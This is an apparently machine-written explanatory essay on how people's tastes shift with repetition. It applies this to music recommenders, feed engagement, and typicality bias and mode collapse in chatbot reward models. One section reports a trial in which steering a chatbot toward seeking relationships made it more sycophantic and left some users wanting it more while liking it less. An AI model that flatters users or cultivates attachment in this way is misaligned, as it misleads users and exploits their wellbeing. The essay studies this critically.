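In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to a moral question. In each comparison, participants read about two imaginary patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. Each description listed eight facts, such as the patient's number of dependants, years on the waiting list and daily drinks. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

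Depending on the comparison, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the one the person usually gave. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 34 to 38%, because the "usual" answer is whichever came up more often. People were much more consistent than chance, but a system that asked each question once would still record a fair number of answers that the same person would reverse within days.

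Keswani and colleagues argue that these reversals are not just random noise, partly because people reversed themselves more on comparisons they found difficult. But noise would produce the same pattern, because under the Bradley–Terry formula even a person whose scores never change reverses herself more often when the two options' scores are close.

Their tests of prediction over time give better evidence of real change in preferences. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people whose repeated answers and model-inferred priorities were both least stable, errors grew over time in three of the four tests. Steady noise around a fixed preference would have kept the error rate level, but growing carelessness would also have raised it.

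The least stable group was also harder to predict overall. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher than the most stable group's with a separate model for each person, and 5 points higher with a single language model trained on everyone's answers. This gap is weaker evidence of change, because no model can reliably predict a person who answers the same question differently within an hour.

The kidney study is useful for thinking about music because it shows that people's answers can change a good deal without satiation. Satiation can hardly have played a part in the study, since people don't tire of favouring patients with children the way they tire of a song. The percentages probably don't carry over to music, because weighing eight facts about two strangers is harder than saying whether one likes a song, and the choices were hypothetical.

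The same change can also call for opposite treatment in the two settings. Keswani and colleagues say that a system should ignore changes caused by fatigue, since a participant's attention span shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. But if Mara is tired of a song, the assistant should take that into account. Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which could mean they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone couldn't show which, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. Mara could answer such a question with one tap if the skip button offered "not now" and "not any more".

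### Why long sessions are weak evidence of enjoyment

Clicks and viewing time are easy to collect, but they record a lot of behaviour that people regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more crisps, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

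In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item has a probability $p$ of hooking the impulsive self, which then goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. If she opens the feed, her expected net benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

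$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers the ones she watches after she has had enough.

Suppose $v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, so that Mara wants five clips on average and gains 1 from each.

| Chance that a clip hooks her | Unwanted clips | Clips per visit | Net benefit of a visit |
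|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | −4, so she stays away |

As the clips become more compulsive, her visits grow from five clips to nine while her benefit falls from 5 to 1. At 0.9 a visit would do her more harm than good, so the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. A company that measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement until she suddenly quit. It also couldn't tell a compulsive feed from a good one. If no clip ever hooked her but she wanted nine on average, she would also watch nine, and her benefit would be 9 instead of 1.

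Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a version of their model with gradual satiation, in which each item is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Users in this version behave in much the same way. Someone can be sated and still keep scrolling, so continued viewing doesn't show that a feed has enough variety.

A longer menu can make the problem worse. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching the impulsive self, at least one thumbnail in a menu of five will catch it 67% of the time. The longer menu also gives Mara a better chance of finding something she really wants, but a company that chose its length by counting clicks would tend to make it too long.

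Return visits are better evidence, because the reflective self decides whether to return. They are still a coarse measure, since in the example Mara comes back whether a visit is worth 5 to her or only 1. How often she returns is more informative, because her alternatives vary from day to day. On a day when her time is worth 1.3 per clip, she would open the feed if the chance of being hooked were 0.5, but not if it were 0.8. Notifications and clips sent by friends weaken this evidence, because they can draw her in before she has thought about whether to visit.

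Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two further checks. A platform can ask people after their sessions how the time felt, and compare the answers for long and short sessions. It can also insert breaks. If many people leave when a break comes, they were probably staying on impulse.

The model describes what behaviour could mean, but the paper has no data on how often people are in this position. The model also assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the person. Someone who thinks an evening of silly clips has some value, even if slightly regretted the next day, would value those four unwanted clips more highly.

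### How well people forecast their own boredom

Several experiments have found that people choose more variety in advance than they later want, so asking them directly how much they want may overstate it.

Read and Loewenstein describe a 1990 experiment in which the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson let students choose snacks for three separate days. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, but only 9% did when they chose each one on the day. Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students, six kinds of snack and a week between snacks. In the basic comparison, 45% of those who chose in advance picked three different snacks, against 8% of those who chose week by week.

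On later days, 84 of the students who had chosen in advance said which snacks they would now prefer. Of these, 37 wanted to change at least one snack, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had planned. They couldn't swap their snacks, so they had little reason to admit a mistake.

Letting the students taste all six snacks before choosing made no difference, and neither did promising them a taste afterwards, so uncertainty about what they liked, or a wish to find out, probably doesn't explain why they chose a mixture. The order of the snacks suggests that students choosing in advance expected to need a break from their favourite, although they already had a week between snacks. Among students who picked one snack twice and another once, 65% of those choosing in advance put the snack they picked once in the middle, compared with 28% of those choosing week by week.

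Read and Loewenstein call this time contraction, the tendency to imagine a long gap as if it were a short one. They asked 122 graduate students to imagine choosing snacks for three consecutive weeks. Among those who answered this question first, 43% picked three different snacks, compared with 26% of those who had just answered the same question about three consecutive days, presumably because they had the shorter gap to compare with. A follow-up with real snacks and 61 students found a difference in the same direction, but was too small to be conclusive.

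Part of the effect apparently comes from people liking a set to look varied, rather than from how they forecast their enjoyment. One Halloween, Read and Loewenstein offered children a choice of two similar chocolate bars. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, less than a minute apart, only 12 ended up with two different ones. If people do like sets to look varied, an app that asks Mara to fill a whole playlist will get more varied choices than one that asks her for one song at a time, whatever she would enjoy hearing.

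Asking for a forecast can also change what people do. Another group of students chose one snack and predicted their choices for the next two weeks. Over the three weeks, 31% of them picked three different snacks, compared with 8% of the students who made no prediction. They may have treated the prediction as a plan, even though the researchers had told them it wasn't binding.

Choices show only what people picked, so studies that measure enjoyment are more useful. According to Read and Loewenstein, Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell (1992) had people eat a bowl of yogurt while listening to the same piece of music every day for a week. The participants expected to like both much less by the seventh day. They ended up liking the yogurt more than on the first day, and their liking for the music fell less than they had predicted.

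*Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) provides the most extensive evidence, from seven studies with 3,356 participants. In three of them, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, and others actually did it again. The predictions were too low in all three studies, even where enjoyment declined. *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, a research digest from Chicago Booth, reports that people enjoyed the second museum visit as much as the first. In another of the seven studies, 92% of people who had watched a virtual tour of a city chose a new city over a repeat, and most were willing to give up some of their pay, 12% on average, to avoid the repeat.

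O'Brien traces the mistake to details that people missed the first time. Someone who imagines rewatching a film replays what she remembers, but when she actually rewatches it, she notices new things. The error was larger for more complex material, as this explanation predicts. Repeats can therefore offer some of the novelty that people learn from, and a system that classes every repeat as stale will miss it.

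### When people are right to want variety

People don't always overestimate their boredom. In *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011), 106 people heard nine plays of either their favourite song or a mix of their top three. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs came one after another, but enjoyed the repeated favourite more when there was a minute's pause between songs.

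In a second experiment, 70 students each chose ten pieces of classical music. When there were two-minute gaps between the pieces, students who chose in advance picked more variety and enjoyed the music less than those who chose as they went along. With no gaps, the two groups picked about the same amount of variety. A third experiment, with 138 students and beach photographs, gave a similar but statistically weaker result. Students who chose in advance picked the same amount of variety whether the gap was zero or 90 seconds, while those who chose as they went along picked less variety as the gap grew.

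Galak and colleagues conclude that people overestimate their need for variety only when their experiences are spaced out. That fits time contraction well, but the evidence is mixed. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001) found in *Which Is Better* that people choosing audio tracks to hear consecutively were more likely to pick varied sets when they chose all the tracks at once, although they liked the less varied sets most. It is also surprising that a one-minute pause could reverse people's preference, because three weeks did so little to relieve satiation in people who had heard one chorus twenty times. Perhaps short pauses prevent satiation much better than long rests relieve it. But the one-minute experiment had only about 26 people in each of its four groups, so its estimate of the effect's size could easily be wrong.

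In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) found that people switched from a favourite to options they liked less, and enjoyed those options less than they would have enjoyed repeating the favourite. Yet when people looked back, they preferred the varied sequences. They gave up some enjoyment during the experience for a better memory of it, which isn't obviously a mistake.

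*A Variety of Effects*, an unpublished draft by Brown and Feinberg (2004), questions part of that account. It reanalyses one of the experiments, in which 59 people each chose a song 20 times. People picked the best song available 49.9% of the time from a list of three, but only 35.3% of the time from a list of six that included three songs they disliked. Brown and Feinberg then adjusted for people rating only the songs they had chosen. After this adjustment, ratings fell with repetition, although the original analysis had found no satiation with the top songs. The same song was also rated about 12 points higher out of 100 when it came from the longer list. The adjustment rests on statistical assumptions that may not hold, but it suggests that people who sought variety benefited from it.

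Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that people underrate repetition when they have time to recover between helpings. They are weaker evidence of how much unfamiliar music Mara should hear. In most of them, people chose among a few options that they already knew or had just sampled, and the study lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks. None could detect the benefit of discovering a kind of music that someone then loves for thirty years.

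Experience may not correct bad forecasts either. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, studied a different change in taste, the attachment people form to things they own. In one class, students predicted they would sell a mug for an average of $3.73 if they had one, but once they had it they wanted $5.40. Loewenstein and Adler suggest that people fail to learn from such errors partly because they forget their old tastes and assume they always liked what they like now. An assistant that recorded Mara's forecasts could show her how they turned out.

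### Choosing the evidence for each decision

Skips are good enough for choosing the next song tonight, for the reasons that defenders of real-time reward give. They are much less suitable for deciding whether to delete a song from Mara's library, because a skip can result from either temporary satiation or a lasting change in taste.

To decide when to bring a song back, the assistant needs Mara's ratings after rests of different lengths, so it should vary the rests on purpose. Her own forecast is a poor substitute, especially if she makes it just after the tenth play. *Predicting Hunger*, a study of appetite and choice, describes the argument that people rely heavily on their present desires to predict future ones, even when those desires are a poor guide. If that holds for music, Mara will ask for too long a rest when she is sick of the song and too short a rest when she has just fallen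 in love with it.

The number of clips a viewer watches per visit is almost useless for judging whether a feed is worth her time at all. How often she comes back without a prompt, whether she leaves at a break and what she says afterwards are better evidence, and they are most convincing when they agree.

The hardest question to settle is how much variety she should have from week to week. If she asks for a fifth of her music to be unfamiliar, the assistant should start there, since it is her music, but treat the figure as a guess. If she agrees, it could then randomly assign each week to have 10% or 30% unfamiliar music, and ask her to rate the music as she listens and the week as a whole when it ends. If she prefers the same mix by both measures, the assistant can reasonably adopt it. If she prefers the 10% weeks as she listens but the 30% weeks in retrospect, more data of the same kind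 won't resolve the disagreement, so the assistant should show her both results and let her choose.

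## What one-off comparisons teach a reward model about novelty

A music assistant that follows Mara for months can compare what she says about a song now with what she says after a break from it. The reward models that train chatbots usually lack such a record, because raters judge each pair of answers only once. These single judgments can err in opposite directions, since raters may mark down an unfamiliar answer that is as good as a familiar one, and may also reward an engaging manner they would tire of within weeks.

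### Why raters prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters show typicality bias, the lean towards familiar text. They draw on the mere-exposure effect and on evidence that people trust what is easy to read. In their model, the reward that raters' choices teach is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$ is how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ really is. The measure of typicality is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the probability that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, gives that answer. A larger $\alpha$ means a stronger bias. (The full equation adds a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels.)

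To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a data set in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and checked whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. It did, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation above average in relative typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness score than an answer one standard deviation below.

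Correctness is only part of quality, though. A clear, well-organised answer is often easy to predict, and a rater who prefers it for its clarity isn't biased. Some of the measured $\alpha$ may therefore reflect good judgement. A second test has the same weakness. Across four preference data sets, five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, but better answers may also tend to be more probable.

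### From a slight bias to a single joke

A chatbot shows mode collapse when it keeps giving a few typical answers even though many others would work. If a user asks it five times for a joke about coffee, it may tell the same one each time. Typicality bias can cause this through the standard training objective, which maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for departing from the base model.

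At the best set of probabilities $\pi^*$, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

to be the same for every answer to the prompt. Solving for $\log \pi^*$ and putting in the biased reward gives

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

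So training raises each base probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, multiplies it by a factor for true quality, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a base model produces two coffee jokes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the jokes are equally good, the quality factor cancels and only the power matters.

| $\alpha/\beta$ | Power | More typical joke | Less typical joke |
|---|---|---|---|
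| 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 6 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 11 | 99% | 1% |

With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the power is 6.7 and the more typical joke gets 94%. This comes from a slight bias among the raters, who would pick that joke only about 56% of the time.

But the 94% figure mixes units. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average per token (a word or part of a word). If each joke is 20 tokens long, 0.57 on the per-token scale is about 0.03 on the whole-answer scale. The power is then about 1.3, and the more typical joke goes from 60% to 63%. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

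### Other causes of mode collapse

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models first learned to imitate example answers from just two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage, and only 4% more when it later trained on comparisons. Another line, with examples from more sources, lost 38% at the imitation stage and a further 23% to comparisons. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

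Typicality bias therefore can't be the only cause, though it may also contribute indirectly. The example answers came from other language models, some of which had probably already been trained on human preferences.

Part of the loss of variety is also welcome. On one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the drop remained when they counted correct programs alone, so most of the lost variety had come from incorrect ones. In story writing, however, the number of effectively distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Each story was better by itself, but comparing single stories can't show that the next one will be much the same.

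Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, which could make the problem worse if training taught the judges to like predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of small models. Training made the models' own stories easier for an unrelated model to predict, by 7 to 9% per token in one family and 24 to 25% in the other. The models' judgments of which story was better barely changed. The researchers put an upper limit of about five percentage points on any growth in the preference for predictable stories, even for the pairs that differed most. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the study used only ten writing prompts and two model families.

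They also found that, when asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check that the base models had passed. One judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the training objective instead. A mixture of equally good jokes earns the same average reward as one joke repeated, so the objective doesn't favor variety, and the penalty for departing from the base model only resists the collapse. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which makes rare outcomes worth more. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward, so two equally good jokes get 50% each. This would help even if the raters had no bias, but it would still reproduce any bias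 in the rewards.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, and the system picks among them. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. That response is the most typical joke when the user asks for one, but when the user asks for several with probabilities, it is a typical spread of jokes, which should resemble the range the base model learned.

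They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with about ten models, drawing 30 answers for each prompt. The table gives diversity scores out of 100, based on how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Lists of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Lists of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

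The values in the last row are 1.6 to 2.1 times those in the first. But plain lists account for about 60% of the gain for stories and almost 90% for jokes, so the probabilities add much less than that ratio suggests. Human raters saw the same pattern in pairs of jokes, which they scored from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Single requests scored 1.83, lists 2.93, and lists with probabilities 3.01. An AI judge rated the quality of the more varied writing slightly lower, with the largest drop for stories, from 59.3 to 56.5.

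*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those answers when asked to list up to 100, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%. Asking for several answers clearly works, and asking for their probabilities may sometimes help a little more.

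### Changing the training

Asking a model for a list restores only some of the variety that training removed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their trained versions on stories that began "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger trained models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

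Their own method separates what a text is about from how it is written. The model first trains on documents that begin with a short note of their topic, setting and characters. Later, when it is trained to be helpful, it sees similar notes, but this training does not adjust how it predicts them. To answer a request, it first writes a note, drawing on the full range of its early training, and then a polished answer to fit. This method lost up to six times less diversity than ordinary training on examples. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the gap. Developers have to include the notes from the start of training, so the method can't repair a finished model.

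Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that models can also be too varied. They measure the chance that two independent answers match and divide it by the same chance among people:

$$R = \frac{\text{chance that two model answers match}}{\text{chance that two human answers match}}$$

If people told the two coffee jokes 60% and 40% of the time, two of their jokes picked at random would match 52% of the time. If a model told them 94% and 6% of the time, two of its jokes would match about 88% of the time, or 1.7 times as often.

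Four small models were trained on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth began near 1, but small amounts of data raised its ratio to as high as 2.2 before it recovered. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two of the models began more varied than human programmers, and training brought them down towards the human level.

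This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' finding that more training examples made stories less varied. The results probably differ because the survey answers came from the population that the models were supposed to imitate, while ordinary chatbot examples cover a much narrower range than the text a base model has read. More data brings a model closer to its examples, however varied those are. Skobelev and colleagues also acknowledge that bias in preference data would persist no matter how much data developers collected.

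Developers can also change how they use preferences. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when it selects training data, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Both work against typicality bias. But when a reader sees only one answer, a bonus for surprise may favour whatever grabs her attention, which is a poor predictor of what she will enjoy for a month.

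### Variety across users and variety for one user

Most of these measures compare independent answers to the same prompt. That reflects a situation where many users each ask once, but Mara asks repeatedly.

Suppose a chatbot has a hundred equally good coffee jokes and picks one at random for each request. Across a thousand users, its jokes would be about as varied as possible. Yet if Mara asks for a joke every morning for thirty days and the chatbot keeps no record of what it told her, the chance that she hears at least one joke twice is over 99%. A chatbot that told everybody the same new joke each day wouldn't repeat itself to her for a hundred days, but everyone in her office would get the same joke each day.

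Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform in the long run. Variety across users addresses that concern directly. Relieving Mara's boredom requires variety over time, which a system can provide only if it remembers what she has had.

Character names in fiction show what a memory of earlier stories can add. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. Names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. Banning the overused names mostly moved the repetition to other names, and more than halved the share of characters whose names appeared in civil registries.

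Their alternative has the model write each story with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. The system picks set $i$ with a chance proportional to

$$\hat p_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's stated probability, $s_i$ measures how common the names have been so far, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly repetition counts against them. Suppose the model gives Elara 70% and Odile 30%, and Elara has been the name of 10% of earlier characters and Odile of none. If $\lambda$ is 20, Elara's chance falls to about 24%. With this method, the rate of shared names dropped to 0.4%.

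Most of that improvement didn't need the memory. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that leaving blanks and asking for several sets cut repetition by 89% on average, and that adding the running count brought the total to 95%. The count also covers everything the model writes, for all readers together. To serve Mara, a system would need a separate count for her, and that count would have to fade if she might enjoy an old favourite again. The system would also need an estimate of how fast she tires of things, which it can't get from a rater who has read two answers.

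### A four-week trial of friendly chatbots

One-off judgements can also be too generous. The best evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census by age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

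The researchers modified the chatbot, Llama 3.1 70B, by finding a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user and adding or subtracting it at five strengths, from −1 to +1. At the high end, the chatbot joked, talked about feelings and experiences it claimed to have, and showed a personal interest in the user. At the low end, it was cool and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

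After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-seeking ones fell by 0.17. People's first ratings therefore overstated how engaging they would later find the relationship-seeking versions and understated it for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any time.

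More friendliness wasn't always better, since the moderate strength of +0.5 appealed most and the full strength put people off.

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and rose faster where the chatbot was friendlier. Meanwhile, people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it. Compared with the others, those who had used the friendly versions also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

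The researchers then grouped people by whether their liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and wanting (separation distress) rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

In the four-week trial, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which fits the separation of wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. But that figure includes people who had the coldest chatbot. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a reserved one, about one more ended up in this group. Among people who had a friendly version and discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11, compared with people who did neither.

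The friendly versions improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit faded too. After four weeks, they made no measurable difference to emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or to loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable benefit over that period is unlikely.

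### How far the trial's results reach

The comparisons between friendly and reserved versions are strong because Kirk and colleagues assigned participants to them at random. The effect of repeated use is less certain. To estimate it, they compared the four-week group with 1,506 other people who had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. At the end, 44% of the four-week group chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used it once. Repeated use probably explains some of this difference, but people willing to sign up for a month of conversations may also differ from those who sign up for a single session.

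The trial measured separation distress with only one question, and the rise came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some of them may just have been sad that the study was ending. The trial grouped people only by the direction of their trends, so a tiny rise counted as much as a large one. Everyone was paid to come back each day, so we can't tell from the trial whether people who wanted the chatbot more would have used it more. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones, and a month is short compared with years of use.

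Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences from single interactions overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this, but the friendly versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, so first-day and last-day raters would have ranked the two manners in the same order. First-day ratings overstate the size of the lead, which matters when friendliness has a drawback. In separate tests, making the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. If Mara would give up 6 points of engagement to avoid that, first-day ratings would favour the friendly chatbot and last-day ratings the reserved one.

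### Recording repeated use

A better data set would include comparisons of sequences as well as single answers. Suppose raters find two jokes equally funny, but nine times in ten they prefer hearing one and then the other to hearing the first one twice. A system that scores each joke separately and adds up the scores must predict an even split, because both sequences have the same total. If it scores each sequence as a whole, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the varied one a score about 2.2 higher, and the reward model can learn that repetition lowers a sequence's score. The data set should also include what each rater had read before.

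A better data set would include delayed ratings from the same people. The companion trial could serve as a template, since participants answered questions after every conversation, at the end of each week and at the end of the month. The data set could also assign the number of sessions at random, say one, five or twenty, which would remove the main doubt about the effect of repeated use.

Even that trial included no judgements made after a rest. The people who had a single session then spent a month away from the chatbot but didn't talk to it again at the end, so nobody knows whether the friendly versions would have regained their early appeal after a break. A follow-up could have half the participants stop for a month and then give everyone one more conversation. As with Mara's songs, a recovery after the rest would suggest satiation.

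To collect such data, the trial needed almost 2,000 people, who produced about 37,500 ratings of each quality. Developers can collect one-off comparisons much faster, so a sensible compromise would be to use these for most purposes and correct them with a smaller long-term panel. On the trial's figures, developers should count a friendly manner's first-day lead in engagement at only about a third of its size. They would have to estimate such corrections separately for humour, style and other qualities, because nothing suggests that people tire of them all at the same rate.

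Panel members should also answer separate questions about whether they enjoy the chatbot, whether they would miss it and how their lives are going, because we can't tell wanting from liking by visit records alone.

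## Whether serving novelty leads people to need stronger stimulation

In the four-week chatbot trial, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Critics of video feeds fear a stronger effect, escalation, in which clips must keep getting louder, faster or more extreme to hold the same viewer. This fear combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that the system offers people stronger material than they went looking for. Testing it requires a record of what the system offered and an estimate of what they would have watched without it. A second claim is that people come to need stronger material to get the same effect. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same mild clip before and after weeks of intense ones and see whether it affects them less the second time. A third claim is that the system harms people. Testing that requires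 a trial that compares people's lives with and without the system.

Any of these can be true without the others. A chess app that sets harder puzzles as a player improves gives stronger material to someone who now needs it, without harming her. A feed could keep showing Mara violent clips that she never sought, never gets used to and hates.

### Why a learner might never be satisfied

Rising standards look like a design flaw in the human mind, but they may help with learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that feel a reward of

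$$f = w_1 r + w_2 (r - Q) + w_3 (r - \rho)$$

Here $r$ is the task's actual payoff. $Q$ is the value the agent has learned to attach to its action, so the middle term shrinks as the agent gets used to a good thing, which is how the model represents habituation. The aspiration level $\rho$ is a standard against which the agent compares every payoff. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ lie between 0 and 1. The agents learned from $f$, but the researchers scored them on their total $r$ and searched for the weights and aspiration level that maximized this total.

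In the main simulations an agent wandered around a grid looking for food. The table gives the average total payoff of the best agent of each kind. The runs differed in length, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| World | Payoff only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
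| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, food far away | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helped because every square without food fell short of the aspiration level, so the agent left the squares it had tried and went to new ones. An agent whose reward included only the payoff wandered at random until it found food.

Habituation helped most when the food moved. If the food gives a payoff of 1 per step and later payoffs are discounted by 1% per step, an agent rewarded only by the payoff eventually values the food's location at 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, one empty visit after the food has gone lowers that value by 0.1, so the agent may keep returning for a very long time. An agent that also habituates and compares values the same location at only 1.04, and one empty visit lowers that value by about 0.2, so the agent soon looks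 elsewhere.

On the large grid, habituation corrected a problem caused by comparison. When the agent reached the food, it was moved to another part of the grid, where it encountered more squares without food. In a simplified version, reaching the food always returned the agent to the start. An agent that only compared became so averse to the starting squares that it began taking long routes to the food. An agent that also habituated came to expect little at the start, so returning there became less disappointing.

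These advantages come with dissatisfaction, if $f$ measures how happy an agent is. In one simulation, agents chose among ten options, the best averaging 1 and the others between 0.87 and 0.97. Comparison brought no benefit: the comparing agent's total payoff was 4,786, against 4,792 for an agent whose $f$ depended only on the payoff. But the comparing agent had an aspiration level of 3.5, so even the best option fell short by 2.5 on average. A feed with thousands of roughly equally good clips is a similar environment, and Dubey and colleagues suggest that people who face many similar options should compare less.

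In another simulation, the values of the ten options constantly drifted up and down. The best strategy started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. It earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for payoff alone, but the agent fell further and further short of its aspiration level. After 1,000 steps that level was 6.5, when the best option would typically average about 5. After 4,000 steps it was 21.5, compared with about 10 for the best option.

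This is a reason people's standards might rise, but it is weak evidence that feeds raise them. Dubey and colleagues set the agents' aspiration levels themselves, and nothing the agents encountered raised those levels. The researchers also acknowledge that treating $f$ as happiness is simplistic.

### How a feedback loop amplifies a mild taste

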